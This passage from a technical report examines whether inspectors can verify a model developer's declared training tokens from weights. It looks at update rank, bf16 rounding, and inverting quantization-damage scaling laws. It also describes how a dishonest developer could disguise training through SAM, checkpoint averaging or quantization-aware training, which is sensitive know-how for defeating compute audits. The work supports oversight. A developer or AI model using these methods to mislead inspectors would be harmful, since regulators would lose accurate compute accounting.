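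| Measure | What it measures | Fine-tuning update | Noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 97.3 | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 81.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 54.1 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1 ÷ sum of squared energy shares | 38.1 | 75.4 | 53.7 |
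| Stable rank | Total energy ÷ energy of the top direction | 9.7 | 43.6 | 17.8 |

The update looks almost like noise by the threshold count but is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The top direction holds 4.2 percent of the energy, compared with 0.6 percent in noise, but most of the energy is in the tail. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, where stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than its noise value.

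Interlacing alone is useless for a full fine-tune, because a nearly full-rank update could in principle shift the whole distribution of singular values. An inspector with both checkpoints can get a better bound by splitting the update ΔW into its r strongest directions and the remainder. Interlacing limits the effect of the first part, and by Weyl's inequality the remainder can move any singular value by at most σᵣ₊₁(ΔW). The combined bound is tight when both r and σᵣ₊₁(ΔW) are small.

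How concentrated an update is reveals little about what the model learned. In Altaf's Qwen runs, instruction data, Wikipedia articles and Python code all gave stable ranks between 9 and 10 percent. DPO gave 5.3 percent with real preferences and 5.5 percent when Altaf randomly swapped half of the preference labels, which left nothing consistent to learn. The most concentrated update came from Wikipedia text with its words in random order, a result Altaf could not explain. An unusually concentrated update is therefore poor evidence of intent to deceive.

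Some work on reinforcement learning suggests that a single direction of the update to each matrix can provide most of the benefit of training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that keeps only the strongest direction of each update and scales it up to the norm of the full update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model performs about as well on reasoning as the fully trained one. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the strongest direction's share of the update grows early in training and is larger with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

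The test enlarged the top direction to match the norm of the full update. If that direction held 5.8 percent of the energy, as in Altaf's DPO update, this would make it about four times stronger than in the real update. The test therefore shows that one amplified direction can be enough, but not that the others have no effect. When Altaf removed the weaker directions, holding 59 percent of the energy, from Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update without enlarging the rest, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 63.4 to 59.3 percent.

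### Sparse updates can still have full rank

An update is sparse if it leaves most entries of a matrix unchanged. Sparsity does not imply low rank, nor does low rank imply sparsity. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.024 percent of its entries but can give an update of full rank, while adding the same nonzero number to every entry gives an update of rank 1. The rank of an update cannot exceed the number of rows that contain a change, but this bound is low only when the changes fall in a few rows. Sparsity does limit the size of the update if the individual changes are small. If m entries change by at most δ each, the Frobenius norm of the update is at most δ√m, and by Mirsky's inequality this also limits how much the singular values can change.

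*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for sparse updates. It compared ten released models with their checkpoints from before reinforcement learning or preference training, and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights had not changed. The changes were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices. In the four models for which the paper reports rank, the updates had 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum. On these figures, an inspector could learn nothing from interlacing about how a reinforcement-learning stage had changed the singular values.

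Rounding distorts both findings. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In bf16, values smaller than about 0.002 are spaced more closely than that, so the test misses some real changes. Zhu and colleagues instead used a test equivalent to exact equality of the stored values, and often found a lower share of unchanged weights in the more recent models they examined.

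A weight can stay exactly the same in bf16 even though training updated it, because some updates are too small for bf16 to record. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by recording the same training steps at several levels of precision. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five kinds of reinforcement learning. At each step, more than 99.4 percent of the weights changed in the 32-bit copy, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent changed after rounding to bf16. In one of the five runs, 2.4 percent changed in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16, and 0.07 percent changed in an 8-bit format. Nearly all of the apparent sparsity in a single step therefore came from the storage format.

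Smaller models behave similarly. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that over 99.4 percent of bf16 weights stayed the same at each step in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the training program kept a more precise copy. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a steadily drifting weight takes 50 to 200 steps to reach the next bf16 value. Rounding can hide important changes. One training step raised a model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84 when the model ran on the 32-bit weights, but the bf16 copy barely moved.

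These figures are for single steps. Small changes add up over a run, so released models have far more changed weights than any one step produces. Which weights change depends on the pretrained weights as well as on rounding. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, and the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. The changes favored small weights, which need a smaller push to reach the next bf16 value, but they also tended to avoid the weights that matter most to the matrix's strongest directions. When Zhu and colleagues rotated a layer's weights without altering the model's outputs, the overlap in that layer fell to chance.

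Rounding can also inflate the measured rank, because it adds many tiny, unrelated errors to the update. Altaf simulated these errors for two later training stages of OLMo 2 1B. Only 13 percent of the directions in the DPO update, and 3 percent in the reinforcement-learning update, were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Rounding may therefore partly explain the nearly full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for similar updates. A LoRA update will also look full-rank once a developer merges it into bf16 weights. The inspector can avoid this problem by ignoring any singular value of the update smaller than the largest that rounding could create.

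### How far real fine-tuning moves the spectrum

The inequalities give the worst case, and singular values often change much less in practice. Zhu and colleagues measured the change in singular values (the left-hand side of Mirsky's inequality), divided by the norm of the original matrix, in several released models. Reinforcement learning left the singular values nearly identical to those of the starting model, even after more than 3,000 steps. They found the same in models trained as agents and in models trained on human preferences. Supervised fine-tuning changed the singular values noticeably more and rotated the strongest directions further.

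He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, divided each singular value in models with supervised fine-tuning by the corresponding value in the base model. In both an instruction-tuned model and a model trained on long worked solutions, the ratios were nearly the same throughout the spectrum and across layers, apart from fluctuations among the smallest values. However, in the model trained on worked solutions, the attention output matrices had higher ratios than the other matrices. The singular vectors rotated, with the input and output directions turning together.

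Zhu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as distorting the spectrum, while He and Cao found that the spectrum keeps its shape. Much of this apparent conflict may come from how they measure change. Multiplying every singular value by 1.05 is a 5 percent shift in Zhu and colleagues' measure, but it leaves He and Cao's ratios uniform. It also leaves stable rank, effective rank and power-law exponents unchanged, because none of them depends on the overall scale of the matrix. If He and Cao's pattern holds generally, scale-free statistics should change less than norms under good-faith instruction tuning.

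He and Cao did not find this pattern when they compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the ratios varied irregularly. The maths model is one of the heavily trained specialists from the previous section. Long training on a specialist corpus can therefore change the spectrum in a way that instruction tuning did not in their example.

Singular vectors are less stable than singular values. By Wedin's theorem, which Zhu and colleagues also use, an update ΔW rotates the subspace spanned by the top k singular vectors by an angle whose sine is at most σ₁(ΔW) divided by the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. In the middle of a large spectrum, neighboring singular values are very close, so the bound allows even a small update to rotate the corresponding vectors a long way. An inspector should therefore prefer signatures based on singular values, or on the few singular vectors whose singular values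 have large gaps below them.

### A stable spectrum does not mean a working model

As the previous section described, Altaf's random updates to Qwen3-0.6B ruined its maths. The experiment also tested whether such damage shows up in the spectrum of the weights. Wu and colleagues had argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the weights. The table compares the change in effective rank with accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths questions used in the experiment, on which the unaltered base model scored 59.5 percent.

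| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Change in effective rank (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base with random update, first draw | 4.1 | 0.50 |
| Base with random directions but the real update's singular values | 5.8 | 0.48 |
| Instruct model (real update) | 64.5 | 0.13 |

A second random draw gave 4.8 percent. Many of the damaged models' answers ran out of space, but even among the finished answers, only 7 to 8 percent were correct, compared with 63 percent for the base model. The update in the second row of the table differed from the real one only in its directions, and it still ruined the model. Its singular values were exactly the same, so its size and all five of its rank measures were too.

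The loss on ordinary text was also misleading here. The random updates raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 18.1 to 33.1 on Wikipedia text. The real update raised it more, to 50.1, because the instruct model had become worse at predicting plain text while remaining good at maths.

This result comes from one model and one task, but Altaf found similarly small changes in effective rank for all seven pairs of base and instruct models tested, at most 0.5 percent for either real or random updates. If effective rank grew as the tenth root of the number of training tokens, a 0.5 percent change would shift the inferred token count by about 5 percent, far less than the developer in the running example needs. This stability is of no use to the inspector if effective rank hardly varies with training, which is a separate question.

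## Estimating training tokens from quantization damage

Models trained on more tokens tend to lose more performance when quantized, and in 2024 two research teams fitted formulas to this relationship. An inspector can measure the damage from quantization and solve such a formula for the number of training tokens. However, the damage also depends on how the developer lowered the learning rate at the end of training, which can matter more than the number of tokens.

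### Taking the measurement

The simplest quantization method, round-to-nearest, divides a group of weights by a scale factor and rounds each result to one of a few levels. Going from 4 bits to 2 cuts the number of levels from 16 to 4. GPTQ, the method behind most of the results below, also runs sample text through the model and picks rounded values that change each layer's output as little as possible. The inspector's measurement takes four steps:

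1. Quantize the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with one method, keeping its settings and sample text fixed.
2. Calculate the average cross-entropy loss of the original model and of each rounded model on the same text.
3. Subtract the original loss from each rounded model's loss. The difference is the quantization degradation.
4. Put the degradation, the number of parameters and the number of bits into a fitted formula, and solve for the number of training tokens.

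This method needs only the finished weights, so it works even when the inspector has no base checkpoint. Each of the three bit widths gives an estimate of the number of training tokens. If the estimates disagree badly, the formula does not fit the model.

The amount of damage depends heavily on the quantization method. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) rounded Llama 3 8B to 3 bits in four ways and measured how much of its above-chance benchmark accuracy survived. The model kept 39 percent with round-to-nearest, 68 percent with GPTQ, 73 percent with AWQ and 89 percent with SpQR. An inspector therefore has to use the same method that was used to derive the formula.

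### Two fitted laws

The idea of reading a model's training history from this damage comes from Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. They studied more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, mainly from Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. They used six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and 20 checkpoints of each, up to 206 billion tokens. They left out later checkpoints because Pythia's training data probably began to repeat at that point. After rounding with GPTQ, they measured the loss on 1,000 web texts and fitted this law, where P is the number of bits:

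degradation = 0.017 × D^0.5251 ÷ (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

The damage was almost the same on Wikipedia text, and two other quantization methods gave similar trends with slightly different constants. A law of the same form also fit released Llama and Qwen models, but Ouyang and colleagues had to refit its constants.

In the same month, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, published a similar law. They trained their own models and rounded them with GPTQ:

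degradation = C × (D^0.5068 ÷ N^0.3439) × e^(−P/0.5907)

Here C is a constant that depends on the training setup. The fit explained 97 percent of the variation in their results. They warn that their constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, because these depend heavily on architecture and data.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 160 million to 12 billion | 30 to 220 million |
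| Training tokens | 1 to 206 billion | 1.5 to 26 billion |
| Effect of doubling the tokens | × 1.44 | × 1.42 |
| Effect of doubling the parameters | × 0.85 | × 0.79 |
| Effect of going from 4 bits to 3 | × 4.9 | × 5.4 |

The two laws agree closely that damage grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. The main objection to them is that a flaw shared by both teams' experiments could also produce this agreement.

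### Running the law backwards

Solving the first law for D gives:

D = (degradation × N^0.2261 × P^5.4967 ÷ 0.017)^(1/0.5251)

A degradation of 0.2 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by 18 percent. For a model with 7 billion parameters that degrades this much at 4 bits, N^0.2261 is about 168 and 4^5.4967 is about 2,039, so the bracket comes to 4.04 million. Raising that to the power 1/0.5251, or about 1.9, gives 3.8 trillion tokens.

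Ouyang and colleagues' table of such inversions gives 4.5 trillion for this case. Rounding in the printed coefficient cannot explain the gap, since any coefficient that rounds to 0.017 gives between 3.6 and 4.0 trillion. The table appears to use a separate fit for 4-bit models. Its 4-bit entries imply that damage grows as D^0.655, which is steeper than the printed curve.

The gap widens for larger models. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a degradation of 0.3, the printed formula gives 22 trillion tokens and the table gives 32 trillion. The European legal threshold for a model of that size is 24 trillion, so the two versions of the team's scaling law would place the same measurement on opposite sides of it.

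Inverting the law also amplifies any error or change in the measured damage:

inferred-token shift = (degradation after ÷ degradation before)^1.9

A 30 percent fall in degradation halves the inferred number of tokens, because 0.7^1.9 is about 0.51. The developer in the running example needs a fall of that size, or about 36 percent on the steeper curve behind the table.

The formula does badly on models outside the Pythia family. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 4-bit degradation of 0.14 for a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens. From that degradation, the printed formula gives an estimate of about 250 billion tokens, ten times too many. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounding Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format raised its loss on web text by only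 0.019. The formula's estimate is then 83 billion tokens, while the developer reports 36 trillion. Neither comparison is a clean test, because the rounding formats and training data differ from those used to derive the formula, and Qwen3-32B has also gone through post-training. But an inspector who receives an unfamiliar model will face the same differences.

Even ranking models from different developers by quantization damage is unreliable. After 3-bit rounding with GPTQ, Llama 3 8B kept 68 percent of its above-chance accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' tests, and Qwen3-8B kept 83 percent despite having about twice as many training tokens per parameter.

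### Why longer training might make a model fragile

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the weights move during training. Early on, weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to work across a range of values, and a small rounding error does little harm. Late in training, the weights barely move, and rounding pushes them outside their recent range. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it.

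A more precise account uses the curvature of the loss. Near the end of training, the loss is close to a minimum, so its slope is nearly zero and what matters is how steeply it curves upward. If rounding changes the weights by Δ, then to a good approximation for small changes:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Here κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ, given by the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). For a random direction, κ is on average the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by the number of weights. Curvature varies enormously between directions, and *HeRo-Q* (2026), which proposes a curvature-based quantization method, stresses that a small rounding error can do great damage if it lies along a sharply curved direction.

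Training has little effect on the relative size of the rounding error. Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of a trained and a randomly initialised Qwen3-32B, and in both cases the rounded matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.996 to the originals. That corresponds to a relative displacement of roughly 0.09, far more than DPO and reinforcement learning moved the weights of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the earlier sections. If the format roughly fixes the size of the error, differences in damage must come from how sensitive the model is to it.

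Curvature depends on the learning rate. Suppose a model has a single weight x and its loss is ½κx², where κ is the curvature. The slope is κx, so a gradient step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηκ)x. If κ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves x further from it than before. An optimizer with a large learning rate therefore cannot settle in a sharply curved valley until the learning rate falls.

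Researchers call the limit of 2/η the edge of stability. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) point out that nobody has proved that language models follow it, since their optimizers adapt the step size for each weight and sample the data randomly. But they found that reducing the learning rate towards the end of training (learning-rate decay) increases the curvature of pretrained models. If a model's fragility comes from its curvature, damage could depend more on the end of the learning-rate schedule than on the number of tokens.

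### The learning-rate objection

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) make this case in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. Some of the projects used a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. This schedule makes it possible to separate the effect of more tokens from that of a lower learning rate.

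SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, is the clearest example. Its quantization damage rose quickly at the very start of training and then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the damage rose sharply, far above any earlier level. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens showed the same pattern. In the OLMo 2 models, the learning rate first fell slowly along a cosine curve and then dropped steeply until the end of training. The damage rose slowly during the first phase and steeply during the second.

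Two of the projects had less regular results. Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, became much more easily damaged by quantization after a brief spike in its loss, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify the cause. In Apertus, which has 8 billion parameters, the damage was large and erratic from the beginning. In both models, the damage still increased as the learning rate fell.

Released models differ in many ways, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and branched off shorter runs, lowering the learning rate at the end of each. The resulting models were trained on about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all had similar damage. The formula from Ouyang and colleagues, however, gives a 3.4-fold increase in damage over that range.

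They then used both kinds of schedule to repeat part of Kumar and colleagues' work. With cosine schedules, damage clearly grew with the number of tokens, as in the original. With warmup–stable–decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had found that their result also held with a linear decay schedule, but that schedule too lowers the learning rate over a long stretch of training. Their test therefore could not show what happens when the rate stays constant until near the end.

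The Pythia data have a related problem, because the learning rate fell throughout the run after a short warmup. Each later checkpoint had therefore seen more tokens and also had a lower learning rate. The fit used only checkpoints from before the end of the schedule, whereas an inspector usually receives a model that has completed it. Ouyang and colleagues' explanation, that weights move less between late checkpoints, also fits the objection well, since they move less partly because the learning rate is lower.

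Curvature measurements in the 160-million-parameter runs support this account. While the learning rate was constant, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose for a time, but the others stayed small and the trace was stable. During decay, all the measured eigenvalues rose, and the trace closely followed the quantization damage. These measurements do not prove that curvature causes the damage, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present that explanation as a hypothesis.

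In the running example, the declared training history implies 214 tokens per parameter, and the true history implies 429. The controlled runs ranged from roughly 60 to 625 tokens per parameter and ended with similar quantization damage. If a 70-billion-parameter model behaves like a 160-million-parameter one, and the developer used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, quantization damage might not distinguish the two histories even before fine-tuning.

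### Other training choices that change the damage

The peak learning rate also has a large effect. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher rates consistently led to less damage. Their models with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses before rounding but different losses after it. The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 7B after 300 billion tokens. In the models trained at lower rates, the rounded weights were closer to the originals, but the loss rose more because the loss minimum was sharper. Watts and colleagues found that damage kept falling as the rate increased, up to the highest rate they tried, which was ten times the best rate for the unrounded model.

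Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, has a smaller effect. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, among models with similar loss before rounding, those trained with stronger weight decay degraded less from rounding.

The optimizer also affects the damage, though estimates of how much vary. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) tested several optimizers on a 70-million-parameter model. Rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by 11.1 percent with AdamW, the usual choice, and by 11.0 percent with Muon, but by up to 14.6 percent with methods based on plain gradient descent. Under the printed formula, the model with the 14.6 percent increase would appear to have been trained on 1.6 times as many tokens as the AdamW model. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) reports much larger differences after rounding the activations (the numbers that pass between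 layers) as well as the weights. At 1.5 billion parameters, the loss after rounding was 3.8 with AdamW and 9.7 with Muon, though the models had matching losses beforehand. An inspector should therefore probably round only the weights.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to reduce curvature. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours minima where nearby points also have low loss. In the 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, SAM lowered the 4-bit degradation from 0.14 to 0.08, which would reduce the inferred token count by about two-thirds.

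SAM also roughly doubles the arithmetic in each step because it calculates two gradients. A developer who used it throughout training would have performed about 12 × N × D operations instead of 6 × N × D, yet the model would look less trained. Even with a correct estimate of D, the 6 × N × D formula would understate the compute by about half.

### How rounding errors travel through the network

By one measure, training made OLMo 3 7B much more tolerant of rounding, which also complicates the idea that training simply makes models more fragile. Chen and colleagues recently compared the hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next) of original and quantized models. In OLMo 3 7B, the error in the final hidden state was 20 times larger at random initialisation than at the end of the training stage they studied. Relative to the size of the hidden state, it was 3.7 times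 larger.

The reason is that errors in a trained network partly cancel. Each layer receives an error from the layers before it and adds its own, which tends to oppose the one it received. In the first 48 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, this cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers would otherwise have added. In a randomly initialised copy, almost none of the error cancelled. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposing part of the error from the middle layers, the relative error at the end of the network nearly tripled.

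Quantization damage can still rise during training, because loss and hidden-state error measure different things. A randomly initialised model predicts no better than chance, so rounding cannot make its loss much worse, however large the internal errors are. As the model learns, it has more accuracy to lose but also becomes better at tolerating errors. The damage depends on both changes, so it need not grow steadily with the number of training tokens.

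According to Zhou and colleagues, the error introduced at a layer depends on the size of the rounding error relative to the weights, the strength of the layer's normal output on the test text, and how closely the rounding error aligns with the activations passing through the layer. Using fewer bits mainly increases the first, while changing the text affects only the other two, so there is good reason to keep the test text fixed. They also found that errors grow less from layer to layer in larger models, which helps explain why both fitted laws predict less damage when N is larger.

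### What the damage shows when the schedule is known

Quantization damage still gives some information about token count if an inspector knows the training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens with one recipe and a cosine schedule, and 4-bit rounding did much more damage to the models trained on the most tokens. Sensitivity also increased with training length under a warmup–stable–decay schedule that used the last 10 percent of training for decay. Their longest runs had 3,200 tokens per parameter, about five times as many as the longest controlled run by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues. The two results may therefore be consistent, with damage nearly flat at moderate ratios and rising at extreme ones. This is only a guess, because the training data and rounding settings also differed.

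An inspector could test this for a particular declaration by training small reference models with the declared recipe. A 60-million-parameter model needs about 26 billion tokens to match the 429 tokens per parameter in the running example. Training it takes less than 10^19 FLOP, under a millionth of the compute for the main run. A second model trained at 214 tokens per parameter would show whether quantization damage differs between the declared and true histories under that schedule. If the damage is the same, the inspector should set this signature aside. If it differs, the inspector still has to extrapolate from 60 million parameters to 70 billion, and no published experiment shows that this works.

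The inspector can also measure curvature directly. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimated the Hessian's trace with Hutchinson's method, which uses random test vectors instead of building the full matrix. The inspector then doesn't have to choose a rounding method, but the learning rate still affects the result.

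The developer declares the schedule, and it isn't recorded in the weights, so a developer willing to misstate the number of tokens could also misstate the schedule. Checkpoints from before and after the decay would help check the schedule, because the later one should be noticeably more easily damaged by quantization if the declaration is true.

Unexpectedly high damage is stronger evidence against a declaration than low damage is for it. Several training choices can make a heavily trained model look lightly trained: a high peak learning rate, strong weight decay, SAM, checkpoint averaging, quantization-aware training and some later training stages. High damage can also have innocent causes, such as a low peak learning rate or a loss spike like Amber's, but these should show up in training logs that the inspector can ask to see.

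## Whether fine-tuning can hide quantization damage

After the main run, the developer in the running example can no longer change that run's peak learning rate, schedule or weight decay. Only later training can reduce the quantization damage, and it must cut the damage by about 30 percent to make 30 trillion tokens look like 15 trillion. Ordinary post-training sometimes does this to some degree unintentionally. Quantization-aware training is designed to reduce the damage, but it often works for only one rounding method, so an inspector can check whether the damage is larger under others.

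### Ordinary post-training moves the damage both ways

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter model from the previous section, to 3 bits after each stage of its post-training. The damage from rounding fell after training on longer documents, rose sharply after a mid-training stage on reasoning data, then fell again after both supervised fine-tuning and anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO. The released model is a weighted average of the preference-tuned model (90 percent) and a mid-training checkpoint (10 percent), and rounding damaged it less than either one.

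Converting these changes into inferred-token shifts is not straightforward. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues plot relative damage, which is the rounded model's loss divided by the original model's loss, minus 1. The fitted law uses the plain difference between the two losses, so the conversion also needs the original loss at each stage:

inferred-token shift = [(relative damage after × loss after) ÷ (relative damage before × loss before)]^1.9

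The correction can be large, because post-training often makes a model worse at predicting plain text. In Altaf's Qwen3-0.6B example, loss on Wikipedia text rose by 35 percent. If relative damage fell by 30 percent in such a model, the plain difference would fall by only 5 percent, and the shift would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. For SmolLM3, any shift would mean little, because its damage stayed level over trillions of tokens until the learning rate fell.

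The SmolLM3 results show that an inspector cannot use one average correction for post-training, because the model's post-training stages changed quantization damage in opposite directions. The reasons are unclear because each stage changed several things at once.

Instruction tuning may have made LLaDA-8B slightly more robust. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over several passes. In *Quantization Meets dLLMs*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) rounded its base and instruct versions and tested both on six general benchmarks. The averages here are calculated from the individual scores, because the printed averages don't match them. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the base model lost 1.5 points and the instruct model 1.2. With AWQ, also at 3 bits, they lost 3.0 and 2.4. The gaps between the two models are small, and at 4 bits with GPTQ both scored slightly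 higher after rounding, by 0.1 and 0.5 points, which is presumably noise. The law also describes next-token loss, so it can't be used to estimate a token count from benchmark scores or for a diffusion model.

### Averaging checkpoints and flattening the minimum

The pattern in SmolLM3's merged release also appears in OLMo 2. The final 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models are averages of several versions, each trained on data in a different order at the end of the run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization degraded each average less than it degraded any of the versions in it.

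They then tested averaging in their 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate. They averaged five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, and compared the result with models that had finished with a normal learning-rate decay. The averaged model was worse before rounding but as good or better after rounding to 3 bits. Their curvature analysis suggests that averaging leads to a flatter minimum.

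Averaging needs almost no computation, but these checkpoints came from the phase with a constant learning rate and covered about a billion tokens, or 1 percent of the run. A developer whose model has finished its learning-rate decay would have to go back to earlier checkpoints and accept a weaker model. Averaging checkpoints from a short, light fine-tune would probably do less, since they would be nearly identical. The closest evidence on this is SmolLM3's merge, which combined models from quite different stages.

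Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), described in the previous section, is the other way to flatten the minimum. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate, once with the usual AdamW optimizer and once with SAM. The two models had nearly equal benchmark averages, 43.2 and 42.9. When rounded to 4 bits, the SAM model lost 40 percent less benchmark performance than the AdamW model. They do not report whether its loss damage was also 40 percent smaller, but if it was, the shift would be 0.38, and 30 trillion tokens would look like 11 trillion.

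This result is the most worrying one for an inspector, but it doesn't show that a light fine-tune can hide the damage. The extra training used about 2.5 percent of the pretraining compute, counting SAM's second gradient. It also took place during the learning-rate decay, when most of the damage normally appears. Preventing the damage may be easier than reversing it, and Watts and colleagues did not apply SAM to a model that had finished its decay.

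SAM's effect also varies between experiments. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, training a 70-million-parameter model with SAM and AdamW throughout reduced the perplexity increase caused by 4-bit rounding only slightly, from 11.1 to about 10.4 percent.

### What quantization-aware training optimizes

Quantization-aware training (QAT) keeps two versions of every weight: a latent weight at full precision and a rounded copy. Each step works as follows:

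1. Round the latent weights to the chosen grid, and calculate the loss with the rounded copy.
2. Calculate how the loss would change if each rounded weight moved slightly.
3. Use that gradient to update the latent weights, as if no rounding had taken place.

The last step is called the straight-through estimator. It is necessary because rounding is a step function. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient gives no direction for the update.

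*Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan, 2025) gives an example with a single weight that should produce an output of 0.75 but can only round to 0 or 1. When the latent (unrounded) weight is below 0.5, the output is 0, which is 0.75 too low, so the update pushes the weight up. When it is above 0.5, the output is 1, which is 0.25 too high, so the update pushes the weight down a third as hard. The weight therefore oscillates around 0.5, although 0.75 would be best without rounding.

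QAT therefore minimizes the loss of the rounded model, and the loss of the latent weights is free to rise. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, measured both in Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| | Loss with latent weights | Loss with rounded weights | Quantization damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, before QAT | 2.99 | 3.68 | 0.69 |
| 4 bits, after QAT | 3.47 | 3.23 | −0.24 |
| 2 bits, before QAT | 2.99 | 16.75 | 13.76 |
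| 2 bits, after QAT | 26.68 | 5.92 | −20.76 |

The last column shows the inspector's signature, which QAT made negative. At 4 bits it fell by 0.93, 0.45 because the rounded model improved and 0.48 because the unrounded one got worse. The fitted laws cannot produce negative damage for any number of tokens, so an inspector who saw a result like this would immediately know that the signature was unusable. A shift of 0.5 requires a much smaller change, since the damage would only have to fall from 0.69 to about 0.48.

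Most QAT studies compare the rounded model with the original full-precision model to assess how good the compressed model is. Here the losses are 3.23 and 2.99, a gap of 0.24. An inspector would instead round the submitted latent weights and compare the result with those same weights before rounding, whose loss is now 3.47. The 0.24 gap therefore does not show how much damage the inspector would measure.

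A developer might also submit the rounded weights themselves. Rounding them again to the same grid changes nothing, so the measured damage would be zero. This is easy to spot because, at 4 bits, each group of weights would contain at most 16 different values.

QAT can have a large effect without moving the stored weights far. Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary model's weights are spread almost evenly between the levels of a 3-, 4- or 8-bit grid. If each stored weight then moves by 1 percent of the gap between levels, about 1 percent of the rounded weights jump a full gap to the next level. The root-mean-square change is 1 percent of a gap in the stored weights but 10 percent in the rounded ones. The previous section put the 4-bit rounding error at about 9 percent of the weights' size. At that error, a relative displacement of 0.003 in the stored weights would change the rounded weights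 by 0.03. The limits on displacement from the earlier sections therefore do little to protect this signature.

### How much training it takes

QAT can repair severe damage with very little training. *Ternary Mamba* (Ganesaraja, Panse and Swathika N, 2026) applied it to Mamba-2 1.3B, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention, with most of the weights rounded to three levels (1.58 bits each). Without QAT, rounding raised perplexity on web text from 17.5 to about 23 million. Perplexity was 21.7 after QAT on 102 million tokens and 20.7 after 307 million. The 102-million-token run took four GPU-hours, about a thousandth of the paper's estimate for the model's pretraining.

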